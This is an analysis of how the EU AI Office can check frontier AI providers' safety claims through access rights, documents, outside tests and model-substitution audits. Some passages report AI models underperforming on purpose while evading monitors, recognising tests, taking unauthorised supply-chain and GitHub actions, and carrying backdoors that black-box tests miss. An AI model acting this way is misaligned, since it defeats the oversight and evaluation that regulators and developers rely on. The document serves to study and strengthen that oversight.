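Industry got more time and more of a say, but not narrower access. BSA had asked the Commission to delete weights and employee-level access from the list and to let evaluators inspect the system state but not modify it. CCIA Europe wanted model access to be a last resort and providers to have at least four weeks to reply. The Commission accepted none of these requests. The most useful concession for providers is the requirement that access suit its purpose, because they can argue in each case that the access requested does not.

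The Future of Life Institute got the declarations of interest it wanted and a rule that lets the Commission dismiss experts who are no longer independent. It didn't get a ban on evaluators taking a job with a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, or a duty to publish summaries of their findings. Outsiders may therefore never learn that an evaluation took place or what the result was.

### Why legal access isn't full access

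The Office has to justify each step using only what it already knows. It must be able to explain why the provider's documents were insufficient before it evaluates a model for compliance, and why the evaluation needs the weights before it obtains them. BSA maintains that interface access with audit trails, joint testing or secure computing environments would always be enough. Uuk cites the evaluation organisation METR, which warned that its test of OpenAI's o3 model could have missed deliberate underperformance and that it had limited access to relevant information. If the Office suspects that a model is hiding an ability, the best evidence may be inside the model, which the Office can't examine until it has justified the need for access.

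Providers can't refuse a request just because it covers trade secrets, since Article 92 names source code. But trade secrecy limits how much the Commission can take and what it can do with it. Under *Article 78* (Future of Life Institute's copy), authorities may request only "strictly necessary" data, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose of the request. This could prevent the Office from keeping one model's weights for comparison with the next model's. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 decision in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court allowed disclosure of trade secrets in a competition investigation only if it was suitable, necessary and appropriate. That ruling doesn't bind the EU's courts, but providers will probably make similar arguments there.

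Security may be a bigger obstacle than the law. BSA cites a 2024 RAND report that catalogued 38 ways of attacking model weights and listed states among the likely attackers. If the Commission took a copy of the weights, it would have to protect them against the same attackers. Examining the weights on the provider's own machines would be safer, but evaluators would then depend on the provider's equipment and staff, and would have to trust that the model they examine is the one the public uses.

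Providers can also go to court before any fine. The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision, but the provider can ask the court to suspend it. Even a short suspension could matter, because the provider may have replaced the model by the time the evaluation starts.

All of this is harder when the provider is outside the EU. The Commission can address its requests to a foreign provider's EU representative, but the engineers who know how a model works are often in California or China, where EU officials have no right of entry. The model may also run on computers the provider doesn't own. BSA points out that cloud companies host many models, that an open model may run in thousands of places, and that a provider may have no legal authority to admit the Commission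 to any of them. BSA proposed a separate procedure for approaching the hosting company, but the final text doesn't include it. If a foreign provider refuses to cooperate, the Commission's strongest option is to restrict its access to the European market, which would also hurt the European firms that depend on the model.

Even complete access to a model would not reveal the decisions behind it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The last claim may be slightly overstated, because the Commission could use Article 91 to request a memo explaining why testing stopped, though only if someone at the company had written one.

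Evaluators who worked alongside a company's staff for months might notice such decisions as they happened. The Implementing Regulation's employee-level access could give this a legal basis, at least for the length of an evaluation. The Office has been exploring the idea and, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

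## What can a regulator learn from documents and informants?

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from documents the provider wrote. The Office can compare these documents with each other, with the provider's public statements, and with reports from people who have seen something different. This works best for specific claims, such as dates and numbers, because a promise to take appropriate measures is too vague to disprove.

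### What providers write, and for whom

The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, which has fields for the model's size and design, its licences, the training process and data, and the computing power and energy used in training. A signatory must have recorded all this information when it releases a model, though it may use its own format. It must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the release.

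Each field also shows who may see the answer, and the AI Office gets the most precise figures. For example, it gets training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude and firms that build on the model don't get the figure at all. Some of the expected answers are surprisingly short, such as the recommended 200 words for explaining the key design choices in training.

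The Office has to request the particular items it needs from the form. Downstream firms should get their part without asking, and the provider normally has 14 days to answer their further questions.

Signatories whose models carry systemic risk write two more documents, which they send to the Office without being asked. One is the Safety and Security Framework, the company's general policy for managing such risks. Under the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter, a framework must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards needed at each tier, and estimate when the company's models will reach the next one. It must also set out who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for this last requirement, which Office staff could use to check a framework point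 by point.

The company must give the Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether it has followed the framework and record each time it didn't. That assessment would be very useful to a regulator, but the Code doesn't expressly require the company to send it, so the Office may have to ask for it.

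The other document is the Model Report, which covers a particular model. According to the copy of the chapter in *AI Act Documents*, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that explanation, and how it decided to go ahead. It must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The samples may be the most useful part, because a score alone doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the task or refused to try. The Office can ask for more samples if the first five look odd.

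The Model Report is due by the day of release, so the Office has no guaranteed time to read it beforehand. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

These rules partly address Martino Lena's complaint that nobody compels providers to disclose their safety choices as decisions. Signatories have agreed to describe the decision to release a model and to keep track of "key decisions" in case the Office asks. But each company writes its own account, and non-signatories have made no such promise. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing how companies make them.

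The training-data summary is the only one of the four documents that every provider must publish. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the AI Office's template as a six-page form. It covers the provider and model, the sources of data (public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data), and how the company respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

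| Document | Who sees it | Claims that outsiders or other documents could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | The Office and national authorities on request; downstream firms see part of it | Release dates, licences, accepted inputs, size and compute |
| Safety and Security Framework | The Office in full; the public may get a summary | Safeguards promised at each risk tier |
| Model Report | The Office in full; the public may get a summary | Test results, safeguards in use, the role of outside evaluators |
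| Training-data summary | Everyone | Websites crawled, dates of collection, models covered |

The public versions of the framework and Model Report can contain little detail. Signatories need to publish them only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

### Comparing documents line by line

Suppose a company promises in its framework to put a filter on biology questions for any model that scores above 50% on a certain test. In its Model Report, the company gives a score of 62% and lists the filter among the safeguards. In its system card, the public report that many developers release with a new model, it says the filter protects all users.

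The Office would compare the three documents one claim at a time. It would check that the report uses the same test as the framework and that the company hasn't raised the threshold since the last version. The Code requires a changelog, so a change should be visible. The Office would also check where the filter applies. If the report shows that some business customers have the filter switched off, the company has been honest with the Office but not with the public, and it may also have broken its own framework. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because they don't have the full Model Report.

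Regulators can also check training-data summaries against other sources. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, compared summaries with the template, lawsuits and press reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Anthropic is a good example because it publishes a separate summary for each model, whereas Google, for one, covers whole model families in a single document.

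| Point to check | Anthropic's summaries | Other evidence | What the Office could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites crawled | No information on specific sites | In 2025 Reddit sued the company for allegedly scraping users' comments | Did your crawlers collect pages from Reddit, and when? |
| Date of collection | "some data was collected up to" a given date | None needed, because the wording leaves the rest of the data open | What is the latest date for each source? |
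| Models covered | Summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, among others | The lab's later list has no summary for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Does another summary cover these models, or do you rely on the 2027 deadline? |

None of these rows proves a breach. Reddit's claim is an allegation, and a summary can omit Reddit without being false. The missing summaries could also have an innocent explanation, since a company may argue that a newer version belongs to a model it released before August 2025. But each mismatch lets the Office ask a precise question, which is much harder to answer vaguely.

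The Office might not look for such mismatches on its own initiative. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission won't audit the content of the summaries but can act on complaints and on alerts from the scientific panel. That leaves much of the comparison to outsiders, who often lack the details they need. For instance, the lab found that Mistral hadn't named its crawlers, so website owners can't block them or tell from their own records whether they have visited.

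### What public gradings can prove

Academics have graded AI companies from published material since before the Act became law. In 2023, Stanford researchers scored ten providers against the draft law. The same year they launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten companies on 100 indicators of openness, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta's Llama 2 ranked first and Amazon's Titan Text ranked last.

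The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition, but the fall is hard to interpret because the companies and some of the indicators changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Those two shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

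The scores also partly reflect companies' willingness to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including IBM, wrote reports about their own models, and the researchers wrote the other six, including those for xAI and Midjourney. Cooperation doesn't guarantee a high score, since OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all submitted reports and scored in the middle.

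The Dublin lab's grading is closer to what EU law requires. Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gives its name. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important questions. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result. In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral or xAI. The document for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The one for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. In it, Microsoft answered a question about what data it had used by writing that it follows all relevant laws, but it hadn't labelled the document as the legal summary.

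The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 training-data summaries by the first week of August 2026, and its count later reached 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now have them too. The threat of fines probably contributed to the increase, though companies also released many new models in those months.

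The number of summaries has grown more than their quality has improved. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, the best came mostly from small or public projects. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+. The lab also lists 46 models for which it believes a summary is compulsory but couldn't find one.

This kind of grading can show that a company left a required field blank or wrote something that doesn't answer the question. It is weaker evidence that a document doesn't exist, because the lab found several companies' summaries almost by accident and may have missed others. A low grade also doesn't establish a breach, because the lab counts the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that fill them in.

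The problem with high grades is worse, because a provider can raise its score by giving a false answer. If a provider answers that it didn't scrape any websites, the follow-up questions no longer apply and the lab leaves them out of the score. This is fair to honest providers, but one that scraped the web and denied it would get a better grade than one that admitted it and gave few details. The graders can't detect the false answer because they can only read what the provider wrote.

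Even a truthful summary leaves out a lot. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that a list of contents won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind their datasets stay hidden. The Model Documentation Form has fields for how a company selected and filtered its data, but the public doesn't see them.

### How outside knowledge reaches the Office

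The Code turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was, or probably was, involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

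A company has longer to report a death than a hack, perhaps because it takes longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and how the company is responding. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

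The Code tries to encourage honest reporting by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. It also has companies keep records before any incident occurs, since logs may be gone by the time anyone notices a problem. Still, the Office can best check a company's reporting when an incident has an outside victim, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did. If a model got around its restrictions inside the company's own network, perhaps only a few employees would know.

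Those employees can use the whistleblower tool that the AI Office opened when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes it as a secure channel for people who work with a provider and promises confidentiality. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports about violations, and the directive bans retaliation such as dismissal. The directive takes effect through member states' laws, so an engineer in Paris can rely on it, but one in San Francisco probably can't. The Code lists "not retaliating" against people who go to the authorities as one sign of a healthy company, without any geographical limit. But this is an example in a voluntary code, so a dismissed engineer would find it hard to use in court.

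Firms that build products on a model have their own channel for reporting the model's provider. They may notice errors in the documentation or find that the provider ignores their questions, but they are less likely to know anything about its safety testing.

Everyone else has more limited options for complaining. The Office's general complaint tool covers infringements by providers of the AI systems it supervises, such as chatbots. A novelist who thinks a training-data summary is false is objecting to something about a model rather than a system, so it isn't clear that the tool covers the complaint. The novelist can still write to the Office, but the gap is strange because rights holders are among the main people the summaries are for.

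The scientific panel can put more pressure on the Office than an individual can. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel can issue a formal "qualified alert" about a systemic risk if a simple majority of its members agree, currently 31 of 60. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If the Office asks for more information first, the two weeks start when it receives that information.

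To get evidence from a provider, the panel member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the members (20 people), and the Office can still refuse. If the provider hands evidence over, only the lead member and up to two colleagues may read it. So most members voting on an alert based on confidential evidence won't have seen that evidence. They have to trust those who have, which may make a cautious panel slow to act.

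The panel can gather information more openly through hearings with outside parties. Its chair can have one arranged if three members ask, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. This may be the best route to the Office for researchers or rights holders without a channel of their own.

### Do documents reward good writing?

One objection to supervising companies through documents is that they may get good at writing about safety and not much else. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, turn this into an economic model. An AI company chooses how open to be and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customers insist on a minimum level of openness, and a regulator can punish harm only if someone produces evidence. In this model the company meets the minimum exactly, because any further openness costs money and helps the regulator. Its effort to reduce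 harm is then

effort = (penalty ÷ cost of safety work) × (H + A),

up to the point where no harm is left. H measures the company's exposure to evidence from its own disclosures and its customers' monitoring, and A is the evidence that independent audits add. If H is small and there are no audits, even a large penalty achieves little.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing. If customers find it hard to switch to a competitor and there are no audits, the company reduces it to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, because customers monitor more when they can act on what they find. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the figures aren't predictions. They also assume that openness beyond the minimum wins a company no extra business, though IBM's score of 95 suggests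 that at least one company sees some value in such openness.

Providers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers to formal requests for information, but a false claim in a Model Report doesn't automatically carry a fine. The AI Office can then ask the same question in a formal request, so that the provider has to correct the claim or risk a fine by repeating it. If the technical documentation or the training-data summary is false, the provider has arguably already breached Article 53.

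This reply is partly right, but it depends on someone discovering the lie, and it doesn't address vague answers. The Dublin lab quotes Microsoft as writing that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which is true whether or not Microsoft used it. If anything, the threat of a fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer such wording. Narrower questions would help, because a direct answer to "which filter did you run on this dataset, and on what date?" can be false.

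Some campaigners want the Office to rely less on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November 2026 by The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, starting with claims about compute and evaluation results.

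## What can outside tests of a model show, and what do they miss?

Testing a model lets the AI Office see how it behaves without relying on the provider's description. A few recorded successes are enough to prove that a model can do something. Proving that a model can't or won't do something is much harder, and that is usually what a provider means when it calls a model safe to release. How close a tester can get to proving this depends partly on the access the provider gives.

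### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access in similar ways. Between them they cover six kinds:

- ordinary queries, where the tester sends prompts to the product as any customer can, with its filters in place;
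- queries with safeguards off, where the provider disables the filters or supplies a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse;
- output probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word;
- fine-tuning, where the tester trains the model further on examples of their own;
- weights and internals, which the tester can inspect and alter while the model works;
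- information about how the model was made, such as its training data, the methods used and the company's own test results.

The first two are forms of black-box access, because the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Seeing output probabilities counts as "grey-box" access, and seeing weights and internals counts as "white-box" access. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify simple fine-tuning as grey-box, since a provider can offer it through an interface without handing over the weights. The last kind is separate from the rest, because a tester could have a model's weights and still know nothing about its training data.

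A model can respond differently to the same query depending on who sends it. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A tester whose prompts look like an attacker's may therefore get more refusals than other customers would for the same requests.

Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues interpret these phrases as meaning black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. If the Office agreed, a provider could satisfy the Code in some cases, such as a minor update, by giving evaluators black-box access. The Commission's own legal right to access goes further.

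Casper and colleagues also list the least access that each testing technique needs. Applied to the Act's main duties, their list gives roughly this result:

| Duty | Least access that can test it | What that access leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep accurate technical documentation | Information about how the model was made | Whether the records themselves are honest |
| Inform firms that build on the model | Ordinary queries | Limits that nobody thought to test |
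| Respect copyright opt-outs | Training data and crawler records | Data the provider has deleted |
| Publish a detailed training summary | Training data | The same |
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods | Internal test reports, plus queries with safeguards off to repeat a test | Tests the company ran and left out |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Ordinary queries for the safeguards; queries with safeguards off, and ideally fine-tuning, for the underlying abilities | Rare failures |
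| Report serious incidents | The company's logs and incident records | Incidents nobody recorded |
| Protect the model against theft | Inspection of the company's systems | Weaknesses the inspectors miss |

For five of these eight duties, prompting the model reveals little or nothing. Testing matters most for the safety duties.

### The case against black-box testing

By January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly been limited to sending prompts and reading the answers. That month, Casper and colleagues published the first full explanation of why this access is not enough.

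A model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss failures that ordinary test questions don't trigger. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves well until it receives a particular phrase. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the tester makes further assumptions about it.

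A black-box tester can't examine the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot declines to answer, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. A company that knows the test questions can also correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Deeper access helps with some of this. With white-box access, a tester can calculate how a small change to the input would push the model towards a failure, so the search for failures no longer depends on guesswork. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, sometimes with only a few examples. Internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box tester can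 only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to internals, a tester can check whether the model represents the user as liberal or conservative. If it doesn't, it has no basis for fitting its answers to the user's politics.

The argument about finite queries is correct, but white-box access doesn't fully solve the problem. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could yet thoroughly analyse the internals of a large model. They also note that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, and that researchers developed several of the best attacks on GPT-4 using an open model before trying them on GPT-4 itself. A tester can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access without having it for the model under test.

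*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It argues that such tests show how a system behaves in practice, work regardless of the system's internal design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. But it defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it might seem.

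Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which researchers altered models' weights or internal signals and found dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. But testers can now learn a lot from queries alone if the provider switches off the safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute showed in December 2026.

### What the UK institute established

The institute tested whether OpenAI's models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design and build, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute worked on it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

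The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Two conditions of the test are important. The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. A test like this doesn't require access to the weights, because the model only has to receive information about the network and reply with its next action.

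This is strong evidence of an ability. If the 12 runs were independent, the institute can be 95% confident that the model succeeds more than about 78% of the time under these conditions. The result also supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, so an outside body has in effect checked a provider's safety claim. The AI Office needs this kind of check for the claims in a Model Report.

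The test conditions limit what these results show about real networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in the public product. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests. An outsider would need the safeguards on to check that figure, so a regulator who wants to assess both the model's ability and its safeguards has to test with them off and again with them on.

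Testing a model without safeguards also carries a risk. The AI Security Institute does this to measure the most a model can do. In an earlier test with internet access, a model took actions on the real GitHub platform that nobody had asked for, and the institute had to notify GitHub. If the AI Office runs similar tests, it will need a secure place to run them.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose instead that a tester tries 3,000 times to get a forbidden answer and never succeeds. If the model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures is

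(1 − p)^3000.

A model that fails once in a thousand requests would still get through a test of 3,000 requests without a failure about one time in twenty. A tester who sees no failures can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the public sends the model ten million similar requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day.

As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials. At ten million requests a day, a tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show that failures happen less than once a day. Ten thousand failures a day may be tolerable if they are rude replies, but would be alarming if they are usable instructions for a biological weapon.

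The real position is usually worse, because trials are rarely independent. A tester may write 100 prompts and send each one 30 times. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the 3,000 trials contain only 100 pieces of information, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%. In most cases repeated prompts add something, and survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

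effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of repeats per prompt and r measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 to 1. With 30 repeats and r at 0.2, the 3,000 trials are worth about 440. The possible failure rate rises to 0.7%, or nearly 70,000 failures a day.

Prompts can also resemble each other in ways that are hard to notice. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. They found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies, which should have made no difference, and that this effect was large enough to change the judging models' rankings. The experiment didn't test for safety failures, but safety prompts from a single team or template could have a similar hidden bias.

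Users also don't choose prompts at random. An attacker keeps trying prompts until one works and may then share it, allowing many people to trigger a failure that was previously very rare. The calculation can't account for this because it assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test.

### Getting less than the model can do

A test may also find no dangerous capability because the tester didn't try hard enough. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on an easier simulated network. The model completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A tester who made only one attempt would probably have seen it fail. Even after ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also plots progress against the amount of text the model has processed, because a model that can work for longer may get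 further. Testers who report that a model "can't" do something should therefore also report how many attempts they made and how much text the model processed.

Outside tests are also limited by how long testers have with the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. They argue that testers with less than three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't develop new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. The UK institute managed to test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but only after months of preparation. An AI Office with its own tests ready could probably do useful work quickly too, though it would still struggle with an unexpected result.

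A model may also perform below its ability. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on some of the company's safety research tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the most a model can do, and reading the model's written reasoning can help a tester tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. A check that takes less work is to ask the provider whether its own tests found anything stronger. OpenAI once told METR's evaluators that their findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The evaluators had to take this on trust, but the AI Office could ask the question in a formal request for information.

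### When the model recognises a test

Most of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with the public. But models can often distinguish test conversations from real ones. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each company's family of closed models.

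The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when models say in their reasoning that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. But it also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was probably the right decision, since the evaluator couldn't tell whether good behaviour in the test would continue outside it.

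A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. Tests of what a model chooses to do are more vulnerable. Li and colleagues point out that the error can go in either direction, because a model might behave well when it thinks someone is watching, or badly when it realises that nothing in a simulation is real. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model took unauthorised actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Every action was simulated, so the model's recognition of this could have raised the rate. But AI systems had already done similar things in real incidents, which prompted the study and makes its result harder to dismiss as an artefact of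 the simulation.

Internal access can help testers detect whether a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that signals inside all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones, at least to some degree. A black-box tester can ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested but can't look for those signals. The Commission can stop a provider from logging an evaluation, which hides the test from the company but doesn't prevent the model from recognizing it.

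### Is the public using the model that was tested?

A provider can change a model after an evaluation without saying so. It may compress the model to save money, update it, or send some requests to a cheaper one. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect such changes, mainly to check companies that host open models. The tests look for differences between two sets of answers that are too large to be due to chance.

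*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both, typically using 25 prompts and collecting ten answers per prompt from each source. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which their characters match. If both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and measure the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

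In simulations, the test's median detection rate for compressed models and models with hidden watermarks was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven of the services ran models that differed from the versions Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the answers.

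*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could evade such tests by recognising the test prompts and answering those with the correct model, or by using the cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is harder to evade because it doesn't need specially constructed prompts. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). It then ranks the service's answer among the others by how probable each is under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from top to bottom.

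These tests are harder to interpret because honest providers also change a model's answers when they choose different settings for randomness, penalise repetition or add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted versions of both earlier tests so that such choices wouldn't raise false alarms. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that swapped in another model 10% of the time.

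*API-TAIL*'s test measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. An honest change of settings usually shifts all the answers together, so the test corrects for any such shift and then counts the individual answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings, the test caught practically none of the swaps, even with 400 requests. This is close to the case that would worry the AI Office, where a developer serves a slightly different version from the one it submitted.

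Closed models pose a further obstacle, because both the rank test and *API-TAIL* require the tester to run the claimed model. Gao and colleagues' method needs only samples of the model's answers, which can come from the same service at an earlier date. The Office could therefore save a few hundred answers during an evaluation and later compare them with answers it gets through an ordinary customer account. It would have to collect some of the saved answers with the safeguards on, or the comparison would detect only the difference in safeguards. A mismatch could also come from a legitimate update, so it would justify asking the provider for an explanation but wouldn't prove a breach.

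Output probabilities would make the comparison more reliable, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, but the provider must agree to supply them or the Commission must require it. An evaluator inside the company could check more directly which version of the model its servers run.

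## Can trusted evaluators look inside on the regulator's behalf?

A regulator can learn what happens inside a company without holding the model. It can rely on trusted people who work inside the company for a while, or on technology that reveals the answer to one question about a model and keeps the rest secret. By the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators had worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, while the technology had barely got past demonstrations. But the companies invited those evaluators, who don't work for the AI Office.

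### What the Code requires

Signatories to the Code of Practice must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test any model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip external testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. It can also skip external testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

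A company that offers a tight deadline and a harsh confidentiality agreement might well find no evaluator, so it matters who counts as qualified. At a workshop in July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they test for, skill in running evaluations, and freedom from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The experts liked the proposal overall but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its report on the workshop in October and describes the report as its current view, which may change.

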